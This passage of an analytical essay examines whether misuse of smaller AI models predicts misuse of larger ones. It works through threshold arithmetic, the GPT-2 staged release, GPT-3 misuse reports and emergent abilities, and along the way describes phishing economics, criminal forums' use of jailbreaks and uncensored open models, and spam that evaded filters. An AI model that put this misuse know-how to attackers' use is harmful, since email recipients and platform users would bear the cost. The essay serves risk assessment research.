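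Hacking that depends on a model's quality was also advancing, among the strongest models. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December, after two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. Within eight days, the same agency had warned about cheap models used against old weaknesses and about the best models' growing ability to break into systems where nobody had planted a flaw. The record of the cheap models would have given little warning of that growing ability.

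### What a smaller model's record reveals

A small model's record is most useful for predicting volume-driven misuse that has already begun. Such misuse tends to be frequent and conspicuous. The NCSC notes that the new hacking frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, although their makers may later put more effort into stealth. The misuse also becomes more effective fairly gradually. If a larger open model wrote phishing emails as good as those of the specialist in the German trial, it would draw about 2.4 times as many clicks from the same number of emails. That increase would be serious, but a developer could anticipate it from the small model's results. The number of emails sent is harder to anticipate because it depends on how many attackers find the business worthwhile.

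If nobody misuses a small model for a volume-driven purpose, the developer has to find out why. The misuse may be unprofitable with that model, as phishing is when fewer than 4.4% of recipients click, and the next model may make it profitable. Or it may already be profitable but something else holds attackers back, as was probably the case with phishing after ChatGPT's release, and a model that writes better would change little. The developer can distinguish these cases by measuring click rates and costs in a trial, but not by counting incidents.

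Misuse that needs quality leaves almost no record until a model reaches the required threshold. A developer would expect to see no working exploits from a small model that cannot write them, whether or not the next model can. Partial results, such as how far the novices in the laboratory trial got through their protocols, are more informative because they can show how close a model has come to the threshold. In mixed cases, the developer has to know whether the small model has already reached it. The 2024 persuasion results are a good guide to larger models only for small models that already wrote coherent arguments.

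A better model can also change whether a misuse mainly needs quality or volume. Tailored phishing was limited largely by quality while people had to correct each email. Czybik and colleagues report that in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier trial by part of the team that ran the 2024 one, emails from GPT-4 drew clicks from up to 44% of recipients, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques drew clicks from up to 79%. Heiding and colleagues judged that three quarters of the AI emails from 2023 needed changes to be credible or relevant to the recipient, but that none did by 2024.

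Checking each email was then no longer worth the attacker's time. In their economic model, at Russian wages, an hour of fully automated phishing earns about $95 more than an hour at an ordinary job, compared with only about $37 more if a person checks each email. Once nobody needs to read the output, only the price of running the model and the number of targets limit volume. Exploit writing could change in the same way even if it remained unreliable. If a model's chance of producing a working exploit rose from zero to 1%, an attacker could run it hundreds of times and test each result automatically.

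Defenders can make quality matter more than volume. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate emails for suspicion, it flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. If a mail provider blocked phishing at that rate, the average automated email's value to the attacker would fall from $1.72 to less than 5 cents, which is below the cost of generating and sending it. Bulk sending would stop paying, and only emails good enough to pass the filter would be worth writing. Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to show that such a filter would be tolerable in daily use, and attackers would adapt to it. Still, defences may change between the releases of two models a year apart, so a drop in misuse need not mean that the later model is less useful to attackers.

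## What an uneventful early stage shows

Suppose a developer releases a small model and, after some months, has seen nobody use it to write working exploits. How much this should reassure the developer about its next model depends on how capable it thought, before the release, a model had to be to help with such work, and on how likely it was to notice misuse.

### Updating on an unknown threshold

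Let *S* be the level of capability at which a model becomes worth misusing. People with different skills and wages have different thresholds, but using a single one keeps the arithmetic simple. Let *F*(*c*) be the developer's prior, meaning the probability it assigns, before any release, to *S* being at or below *c*. The small model has capability *c*<sub>1</sub> and the next one *c*<sub>2</sub>.

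If people succeed in misusing the small model, *S* is at or below *c*<sub>1</sub>, and the larger model will be past it too. If the developer was certain to notice such misuse and saw none, *S* is above *c*<sub>1</sub>. The probability that the next model passes the threshold is then the share of the remaining possibilities that lie at or below *c*<sub>2</sub>:

[*F*(*c*<sub>2</sub>) − *F*(*c*<sub>1</sub>)] / [1 − *F*(*c*<sub>1</sub>)].

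Climate economists use the same rule. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) model a government that knows there may be a dangerous temperature threshold but not where it is. They assume the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and some upper limit. Each safe rise then makes the next rise of the same size riskier, because it shrinks the range where the threshold could be.

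For AI models, suppose the threshold *S* is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 and each release adds 20 points of capability. The first release, at 120, has a 20% chance of passing the threshold. If each release turns out to be safe, the chance rises to 25% for the second, 33% for the third, 50% for the fourth and 100% for the fifth. A run of uneventful stages is therefore not in itself a reason to feel safer about the next one.

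Developers of open-weight models can't be certain of noticing misuse. Let *d* now stand for the chance that the developer would notice misuse if the small model were past the threshold. (In the earlier bound, *d* was the distance between two models.) An uneventful stage can come about in two ways. Either the small model is below the threshold, which has probability 1 − *F*(*c*<sub>1</sub>), or it is past the threshold and the developer noticed nothing, which has probability (1 − *d*)*F*(*c*<sub>1</sub>). Together these come to 1 − *dF*(*c*<sub>1</sub>). The same reasoning applied to the cases in which the larger model is past the threshold gives

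probability that the next model is past the threshold = [*F*(*c*<sub>2</sub>) − *dF*(*c*<sub>1</sub>)] / [1 − *dF*(*c*<sub>1</sub>)].

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, the first stage is at 120 and *d* = 0.5, then the denominator is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The risk is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9, or 33%, for a model at 140 and (0.8 − 0.1)/0.9, or 78%, for one at 180.

| | Next model at 140 | Next model at 180 |
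|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 40% | 80% |
| After an uneventful stage at 120, with an even chance of noticing misuse | 33% | 78% |
| After an uneventful stage at 120, with misuse certain to come to light | 25% | 75% |

Even perfect monitoring barely changes the estimate for the larger step. An uneventful stage multiplies the chance that the next model is still *below* the threshold by 1/(1 − *dF*(*c*<sub>1</sub>)), which is 1.11 here, whatever the size of the step. That chance rises from 60% to 67% at 140, but only from 20% to 22% at 180.

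The 33% also has two parts: an 11% chance that the small model was already past the threshold and the developer missed the misuse, and a 22% chance that the threshold lies between 120 and 140. Holding back the larger model does not prevent the misuse that the small one already makes possible.

All these figures depend on the prior, usually more than on the evidence. If the developer thinks *S* could be anywhere from 100 to 300, the risks before any release are 20% at 140 and 40% at 180. An uneventful stage at 120, with *d* = 0.5, lowers them to 16% and 37%. Raising the upper limit to 300 lowers the estimated risk for the 180 model by 41 percentage points, while the uneventful stage lowers it by two or three.

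The same problem arises in medicine, where a trial may record no cases of a side effect. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting recommendations in such cases, and that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. They recommend using all the available information to form the prior and reporting the full range of uncertainty. A developer following this advice would publish, before the first release, its estimate of where the threshold lies, so that others could see how much of its later confidence came from the waiting period.

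### When misuse says more than its absence

In the example, the developer has a 10% chance of noticing misuse of the small model, which would raise its estimate for the 140 model from 40% to 100%. It has a 90% chance of noticing nothing, which would lower the estimate to 33%. The average of the two new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the original 40%, so the unlikely outcome moves the estimate much more than the likely one.

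The asymmetry would reverse if the developer expected misuse. If it thought the small model was 80% likely to be past the threshold, and it had a 90% chance of noticing misuse, an uneventful stage would lower that 80% to 29%. But a developer chooses a model for its first stage because it thinks the model is probably harmless, and the more confident it is of that, the less it can learn from an uneventful stage.

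Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds the same pattern in safety tests, where evaluators send a model harmful requests and count its harmful answers. Kaur compares two possible models, one of which gives harmful answers half as often as the other, and measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles or halves the odds. If the riskier model gives harmful answers at a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 520 requests with no harmful answers provides only 0.04 bits of evidence for the safer model, while a single harmful answer provides almost one bit for the riskier model. If the rate is 1%, a test with no harmful answers provides 3.8 bits for the safer model, which is strong evidence. A single harmful answer would also favour the safer model at that rate, because the riskier one should have given about five. At rates above about 0.13%, a test with no harmful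 answers is stronger evidence than a test with one.

Kaur separately considers whether a model can produce a given harmful output at all, which is closer to the question of a threshold. A single reproducible output is nearly conclusive evidence that it can. Finding no such output is very weak evidence that it can't, because testers would probably also find none in a capable model that rarely produces it.

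Misuse is this informative only if it worked. Criminals also advertise and buy AI tools that don't help them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied 97,895 cybercrime forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. They found a great deal of excitement about "Dark AI" (chatbots advertised as free of safeguards) and many requests for free access, but almost no accounts of anyone using one successfully. A developer that counted those advertisements as misuse would have wrongly concluded that the models were past the threshold.

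### How misuse can escape notice

An early stage reveals misuse only if somebody tries the model for the harmful purpose, the misuse begins before the developer decides on the next release, and the developer sees it. If these have chances of 80%, 70% and 50%, each given the ones before it, *d* is 28%. An uneventful stage at 120 then lowers the risk at 140 only from 40% to 36%.

People may ignore a small model because they can already get a better one. The forum users that Hughes and colleagues studied mostly wanted mainstream chatbots and looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. One much-publicised criminal chatbot ran on GPT-J 6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. When its apparent developers closed it, they wrote that anyone could get equal or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. A model's usefulness for misuse depends on what people could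 do without it, so a small model may add nothing while a better one is available.

Better safeguards on hosted models can lower the level of capability at which an open model becomes worth misusing, even without any new release. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for hosted models were hard to find and often stopped working within days. They began sharing established jailbreaks for open models that they could run themselves, although those models were generally weaker and slower and needed a lot of computing power.

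Misuse of a small model shows that a larger one is capable enough to be misused, but the formula overstates the risk if few criminals have the hardware to run the larger model. Hardware requirements offer only weak protection, however. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that people often compress "uncensored" open models, which lack safeguards against harmful content, to run them on cheaper machines. Others build the models into online services, so customers don't need the hardware themselves. One such service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users.

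Misuse also takes time to appear. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, criticise threshold models in which the damage appears at once, because those models treat every level already reached without disaster as safe. In their own model, crossing the threshold starts a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. Even after a period without disaster, there is some probability that a catastrophe is already on its way, which they call the "legacy of the past".

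They assume that the catastrophe, once under way, has the same chance of arriving at each moment until it does. For a model release, this gives *d* = 1 − e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>, where *t* is the time since release and *m* is the average delay before the developer notices misuse. The next table uses the same example, with an average delay of six months.

| Months without visible misuse | *d* | Small model already past the threshold | Next model at 140 past it | Next model at 180 past it |
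|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 39% | 13% | 35% | 78% |
| 6 | 63% | 8% | 31% | 77% |
| 12 | 86% | 3% | 27% | 76% |

An uneventful year, compared with three months, greatly lowers the estimated chance that the small model is already dangerous, but hardly changes the estimate for a model at 180.

The timing of releases matters as well as the total wait. Suppose that fifteen months ago one developer published a model at 140 and another published a model at 120, and that the second developer published its own model at 140 only three months ago. Neither has seen any misuse. The chance that the model at 140 is past the threshold is about 5% for the first developer and about 19% for the second, even though both have had open models available for fifteen months without an incident.

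Real delays are probably less regular than this. Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of jailbreaks picked up only some months after ChatGPT's release. Criminals began using AI coding tools on a large scale in January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. As Martin reported, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI could transform hacking within months, but the rise in attacks that the NCSC described began only in September. According to Martin, one hacking framework, Artex, got most of the attention. If attackers are waiting for someone to adapt a tool, almost no misuse will appear until the tool is ready, and the early months of a waiting period will be less informative than the table suggests.

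Finally, successful criminals have reasons to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains their findings, since sellers want to advertise and hackers gain status by showing off a method that works. The forums also discussed AI at length where it was helping, as with spam websites and social media bots. This is a good argument about the people who use such forums, but it applies much less to organised criminals and governments, which the study did not cover. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI also found these groups hard to observe when it released GPT-2.

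How much misuse a developer finds also depends on where it looks. To find uncensored models on Hugging Face, Lin and colleagues mapped how 17,104 models and their training datasets derived from one another, then trained a program to infer from these links which models lacked safeguards. It identified 11,598, and all 84 that the researchers checked by hand were uncensored. The most popular, a 7-billion-parameter model, had more than 19 million downloads. The researchers also found 229 applications that used such models on the code-sharing site GitHub and 52 on the web, but only 32 listings on the three underground forums they searched. A developer that watched only those forums would have missed most of this activity. Much of it is not criminal, since the models have many legitimate users and the applications mostly offer uncensored chat and erotic role-play, but some applications produced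 sexual content about children or malicious code.

Hughes and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they had a language model pick out threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. The selected threads were misleading on their own because they left out other uses of AI that were far more common on the forums.

### What failed attempts add

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives doctors a simple rule for estimating risk. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 300 operations without a complication, for example, the risk could be as high as 1%, since a higher risk would have produced at least one complication more than 95% of the time.

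The developer of an open model can't apply this rule to misuse because it doesn't know *n*. Downloads are a poor substitute, as most people who download a model have no harmful purpose. If 300 competent people have tried to write an exploit with the model and failed, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%. If only ten have tried and failed, it could be as high as 26%. If nobody has tried, an uneventful stage is no evidence about the model. Reports of failed attempts help to distinguish these cases, since all three have zero successful attacks.

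Failed attempts can also show how close a model has come to succeeding. If an attack has ten steps and a model has a 30% chance of completing each one, the whole attack succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts. If the chance is 60% per step, it succeeds about six times in 1,000. Even the better model would, more often than not, have no successes in a hundred attempts, so counting harms usually wouldn't distinguish the two models.

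The difference matters for the next release. If each model's successor is 20 percentage points more likely to complete each step, the weaker model's successor will succeed in 0.1% of attempts and the stronger model's in 11%. A record of how far each attempt got would distinguish the two models. A hundred failures by the stronger model would include about 250 attempts at individual steps, enough to estimate its chance of completing each step to within about six percentage points.

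Such records contain little evidence about the end of the task. If a model succeeds at each step 60% of the time, only about one attempt in a hundred reaches the tenth step. Judging from the early steps will overstate how close the model is to success if the tenth step is much harder than the others, and understate it if that step is much easier.

Partial failures can be a warning of disaster, as they were before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, when hot gas leaked through a sealed joint in one of its booster rockets. No earlier launch had ended in disaster, but engineers had found heat damage to the seals after several of them, and the damage was more common in cold weather. Challenger launched on a much colder morning than any shuttle before it.

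Complaints on criminal forums can serve a similar purpose. In the early years that Hughes and colleagues studied, people complained that AI tools couldn't produce usable code without expert help. Beginners still said so in 2026, but others were announcing finished AI-assisted projects and complaining that they couldn't make money from them. A developer reading the second group's complaints would learn that a better coding model might add little to their profits, and that a tool for finding customers might add a lot.

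Developers can also gather evidence from failed attempts by having skilled testers try the harmful task under controlled conditions. In Kaur's invented example, testers succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with a safe one. A single failure then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless answers in a routine test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. In the running example, that failure would lower the chance that the model at 120 is already past the threshold from 20% to under 3%, whereas an uneventful stage with *d* = 0.5 lowers it only to 11%.

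A test with a high success rate can also be uninformative. If testers succeed 90% of the time with safe and dangerous models alike, a failure is no evidence that a model is safe. This could easily happen when the testers are experts who can do the task unaided, so a developer needs to know how often the same testers succeed without the model.

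## The GPT-2 release as a test case

OpenAI and its research partners ran the same tests on several sizes of GPT-2, so their findings show how well a smaller version's results could have predicted a larger version's.

| Parameters | Average credibility of unselected stories (1 to 10) | Readers who found hand-picked stories credible | Accuracy of a simple detector | Accuracy of a stronger detector trained on the smallest model's text |
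|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | not tested | not tested | 88% | 99% |
| 355 million | 6.07 | 66% | in between | 97% |
| 774 million | 6.72 | about 75% | in between | 91% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | about 75% | 74% | 79% |

### How believable the stories were

The credibility figures come from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. Their first test simulated a propagandist with good English and time to pick the best stories. GPT-2 continued the opening of a *New York Times* report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and the researchers kept the two to four most readable stories from each batch of 20 to 25. According to the study's *Appendix* (2020), they rejected drafts that contained grammatical or factual errors or wandered off the subject, including one that switched from North Korea to a green Easter cake.

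Readers found the best stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models reached about 75%, statistically indistinguishable from the real article. But with so few stories per model, one unusually good story could change the ranking. One story from the 774-million-parameter model outscored both the real article and the largest model's stories. OpenAI at first reported that the 774-million-parameter model sometimes did better than the largest one, and Solaiman and colleagues revised this after further tests.

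The second test had no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models and used a short script to remove advertisements and unfinished sentences. For each model, 200 people each read a different story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

Accuracy varied more between models than believability or clarity did, but it mattered less to readers. People who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author.

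### Average quality and peak quality

Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the average score by 0.65 points. The next doubling raised it by only 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant. This small gain made OpenAI more inclined to publish the largest model. OpenAI's argument is somewhat persuasive, since a propagandist gains little from a larger model if readers can barely tell their outputs apart.

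A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about two points, which is a guess, the true gain could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.6, which is almost as large as the gain from the previous step.

The average score also understates the larger model's advantage for anyone who selects stories before publishing them. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the largest model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave a 10 and another 19 gave a 9, compared with 14 and 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. At those rates, a propagandist who published only stories scoring 9 or 10 could use 14% of the smaller model's drafts and 19% of the larger model's. The propagandist would read about seven drafts for each one published with the smaller model and about five with the larger.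 That is about a quarter less reading, although the average score rose by only 3%.

Such a difference can put two models on opposite sides of a usefulness threshold. By Musser's rule, someone who reviews drafts six times as fast as they could write them needs about 17% of the drafts to be usable. The largest model would exceed that threshold, but the 774-million-parameter model would not. The cutoff of 9 or 10 is arbitrary, and the gap between 28 and 38 readers could be chance, especially since a high score might reflect a trusting reader. Still, the example shows that a developer needs to know the whole distribution of quality, because two models with similar averages can produce different amounts of usable text.

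Once a model's best stories matched a real article, the hand-picked test had little room to show improvement, so a flat result could mean either that the models had stopped improving or that the test could no longer detect improvement. Another limitation was that every story continued the same news report.

Neither test measured how useful GPT-2 would be to a propagandist. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) found that reading AI-written stories did little to change people's views on policy. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which had given the researchers early access to the model. The finding suggests that even the largest GPT-2 was a weak tool for changing minds, however believable its stories were.

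### How easily software could recognise the text

Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect. OpenAI's simple detector looked at which words and pairs of adjacent words appeared in a text. On an even mixture of GPT-2 output and ordinary web pages, where guessing would be right half the time, its accuracy fell from 88% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 chose each word from only its 40 most likely options, which makes the text more predictable, accuracy fell less, from 97% to 93%.

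The last column of the table comes from a stronger detector, which OpenAI built by fine-tuning another language model. The test used GPT-2 text generated with nucleus sampling, which picks each word from a group of likely words that grows when many continuations are plausible. A detector trained on the smallest model's text was right 99% of the time on that model's text but only 79% of the time on the largest model's. A detector trained on the largest model's text was right 96% or 97% of the time on text from every model size.

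Publishing a larger model therefore helps defenders, who can train their detectors on its output. Defenders with only the smaller model are poorly prepared for text from a larger one that somebody else has built.

Even the better detectors were not accurate enough to use alone. If 1% of posts on a platform came from GPT-2 and a detector was right 95% of the time on both human and machine text, only about 16% of the posts it flagged would be from GPT-2. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

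A developer who had seen only the stronger detector's first two results, 99.3% and 96.6%, and expected the same 2.7-point drop at each further step would have predicted about 91% for the largest model, 12 points too high. The same method applied to the first two credibility scores would have predicted 7.37 for the largest model, but the actual score was 6.91. Extrapolation therefore underestimated the fall in detection and overestimated the rise in credibility, within a single model family whose parameter count grew by about 2.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times at successive steps.

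A model's text could also become harder to detect after the model's release. Researchers developed nucleus sampling between February and November 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, and text generated with it was the hardest for OpenAI's detectors to classify. Anyone who had already downloaded the weights could use the new method.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The copies produced text that mostly fitted each ideology, and an existing detector, Grover, recognised much less of it than of text from the original model. But Grover rarely mistook human writing for machine text, so an account would be suspicious if Grover flagged even 1% or 2% of its posts.

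### What the monitoring found

OpenAI watched forums and websites where people had previously organised hate campaigns or spread disinformation. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a few had explicit plans, but it found no malicious code in circulation and no large-scale misuse. OpenAI attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, mostly to press coverage. The people seemed to know little about machine learning. By November some were talking about spam and phishing, but OpenAI had not seen anyone write code or instructions for either.

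OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it said that governments and other highly skilled groups were hard to observe and that it could not devote significant resources to countering them. The monitoring therefore provided little evidence about whether the people most able to misuse the model did so.

Misuse remained limited after the full release. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI reported fewer experiments with misuse since the spring of 2019 and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts OpenAI consulted had seen no change in the operations that might benefit from language models. They thought the models might not be worth a large investment because nobody had convincingly shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text.

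OpenAI expected the largest GPT-2 to cause little misuse, and as far as anyone could see, this was correct. The result only weakly supports inferring a larger model's misuse from that of smaller ones, because anyone who assumed GPT-2 was not useful enough to misuse would have made the same prediction.

The smallest model could already do some harmful tasks. Solaiman and colleagues cite research in which a fine-tuned 124-million-parameter GPT-2 wrote fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. In *NotRealNews.net*, Dantuluri describes an experiment that used a model of the same size to run a network of fake news sites, with free computing from eight Google accounts and four hobbyist computers. By Dantuluri's own count, the network received 12 million impressions over seven months. Would-be spammers therefore lacked something besides better text.

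OpenAI thought that ease of use might be decisive. Getting consistently convincing messages from GPT-2 still required a person to check them, and OpenAI expected this difficulty to encourage somebody to build a simple public interface. It compared the risk to an app that had let unskilled people make deepfakes, and said the timing was hard to predict. If ease of use was the obstacle, the lack of discussion of the small models on the forums was weak evidence about the effect of larger ones.

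The evidence was also thin. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's interview-based study, quotes an OpenAI employee who recalled a colleague pointing out in April 2019 that the company was "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions. Only four outside groups had formal partnerships to study the larger models, and each worked on a separate question. OpenAI released the largest model less than three months after the 774-million-parameter model, which left little time for misuse to develop and be discovered.

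Restricted access also encouraged replication. Two Brown University students wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it from OpenAI, so they built their own version and published it in August 2019. One of them later told Shevlane that a patient person could have trained such a model for under $10,000. By November, a comparable model had been public for more than two months. This made withholding the original less useful and gave OpenAI some direct evidence that such a model did not immediately lead to visible misuse.

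### The step to GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. That is almost seven doublings, compared with about three and a half from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest. From June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an interface that it controlled, first to a limited group of users. It did not use GPT-2's record to justify publishing GPT-3's weights.

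On one measure, GPT-2's flattening scores were a reasonable guide to larger models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, the four smallest roughly matching the sizes of GPT-2. It showed about 80 Americans per model a set of short news articles and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Readers were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 62% for the fourth, and 52%, barely better than guessing, for the largest, which was more than a hundred times bigger than the fourth. Accuracy fell 14 points over the tenfold increase in size that GPT-2 had covered, but only 10 points over the much larger increase beyond it. This test too was near its limit, because readers couldn't do much worse than guessing.

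The larger change was that users had to do less work. The Middlebury researchers had needed 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer to fine-tune GPT-2 on extremist writing, and everything it wrote afterward sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 could imitate a style from a few examples in its instructions. The researchers' paper *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) describes GPT-3 as much more flexible and as offering "a vastly reduced barrier to entry". A credibility score for finished articles does not measure that kind of improvement.

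*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a May 2021 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at writing many short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It could also imitate the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory and rewrite news articles from a different point of view. It did less well on longer stories without a person involved, and CSET found that extreme headlines steered it more reliably than neutral ones.

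CSET also tested persuasion. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the proportion opposed to sanctions on China doubled. GPT-2's stories hardly changed readers' views, but the comparison is not fair because CSET used several short arguments on a different issue and did not test a smaller model on the same task. Its results therefore show that GPT-3 was useful to a propagandist, but not that its larger size was the reason.

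OpenAI soon saw far more misuse of GPT-3 than it had of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had by then stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. GPT-3 was more capable and easier to use, but OpenAI could also see how customers were using it, which it could not do with GPT-2. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures how much each difference contributed to the increase in observed misuse.

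### What GPT-2's record could and could not predict

OpenAI's 2019 reports gave a fair idea of the kinds of misuse to expect from GPT-3, but not of which would be common. OpenAI had worried most about disinformation, and it was surprised by how many people used GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products or role-play racist fantasies. It had also focused on long articles, which the GPT-2 credibility tests used, and so limited the length of GPT-3's outputs. The limits had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to think that short posts might be more dangerous.

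The spam that forum users had discussed in 2019 eventually appeared. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes AkiraBot, a program that used the small hosted model GPT-4o mini to write a different advertisement for each targeted website. The operation went unnoticed for four months until outside security researchers reported it. GPT-2's record contained the idea for this campaign, but no evidence of how capable or cheap a model would have to be before somebody tried it at this scale.

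Influence operations took longer to document. In early 2024, more than four years after the last GPT-2 release, OpenAI began publishing reports on the operations it had disrupted, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). The delay partly reflects when the company started reporting. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* describes many operators using its models for routine work, such as summarising social media posts or debugging code. The CopyCop network also appears to have used Llama 3, which suggests that propagandists adopted open weights once better ones were available.

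Skilled groups remained as hard to observe as OpenAI had warned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a ChatGPT user who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports. These suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, as part of an effort to silence critics that involved at least hundreds of staff. OpenAI learned of the operation only because someone used its hosted service to edit the reports.

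## Emergent abilities and the argument that they are an artefact of measurement

Detection rates for GPT-2's smaller versions followed a trend, although extrapolating it gave a rate for the largest version that was 12 points too high. On some tasks there is no such trend to extrapolate, because smaller models score no better than guessing and then a larger one succeeds. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

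One of their examples is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that on three-digit addition alone, GPT-3 was right 1% of the time with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

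Another example resembles a staged release in which the early stages are uneventful. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with a broadly similar design. The task had needed a larger model, but there was no sign of this in GPT-3's scores.

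The size at which an ability appears also changes as training methods improve. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed close to chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better.

### What counts as emergence

Researchers disagree about the definition of emergence as well as the evidence for it. Wei and colleagues define it by scale, but Wei concedes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that almost any ability is then emergent if the comparison is with a model of one or two parameters. Other researchers define it by how well a model has learned to predict text, whatever its size. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose work Berti and colleagues discuss, ask for evidence of a new mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour more simply than the individual weights do. Havlík (2025) argues from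 a philosophical perspective in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the dispute over scoring misses the point, because a network's abilities arise from many simple units acting together, as emergent properties do in physics and biology.

For a developer releasing models in stages, the most important part of the definition is unpredictability. Even a gradual rise in ability can be dangerous if the developer does not foresee it, while a sharp rise is manageable with warning. An internal mechanism would matter mainly if researchers could detect it before the ability appeared in the model's behaviour.

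### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its loss on a token is a penalty that grows as the model assigns the correct token a lower probability. Average loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, and Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with the formula

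loss per token = (*N*/*c*)<sup>*α*</sup>,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is a negative one. The chance of getting a single token right is then *p* = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that an answer is *L* tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. (*L* and *p* had other meanings in earlier formulas.) If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of earning the mark is

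*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*<sup>*L*</sup>.

A score that gives partial credit by counting wrong tokens would instead be about *L*(1 − *p*). The next table compares the two scores for a five-token answer, using invented values of 1 billion for *c* and −0.5 for *α*.

| Parameters | Chance that one token is right | Average number of wrong tokens out of five | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
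| 100 million | 4% | 4.8 | 1 in 7 million |
| 1 billion | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 10 billion | 73% | 1.4 | 21% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

As models grow, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the chance of a completely correct answer seems to jump from near zero between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters.

Small tests make the jump in ability look more sudden than it is. On a test of 100 questions, the 1-billion-parameter model would score zero about half the time, although its true score is 0.7%. Testing only a few large models adds to the problem, because the curve then has no points between failure and success.

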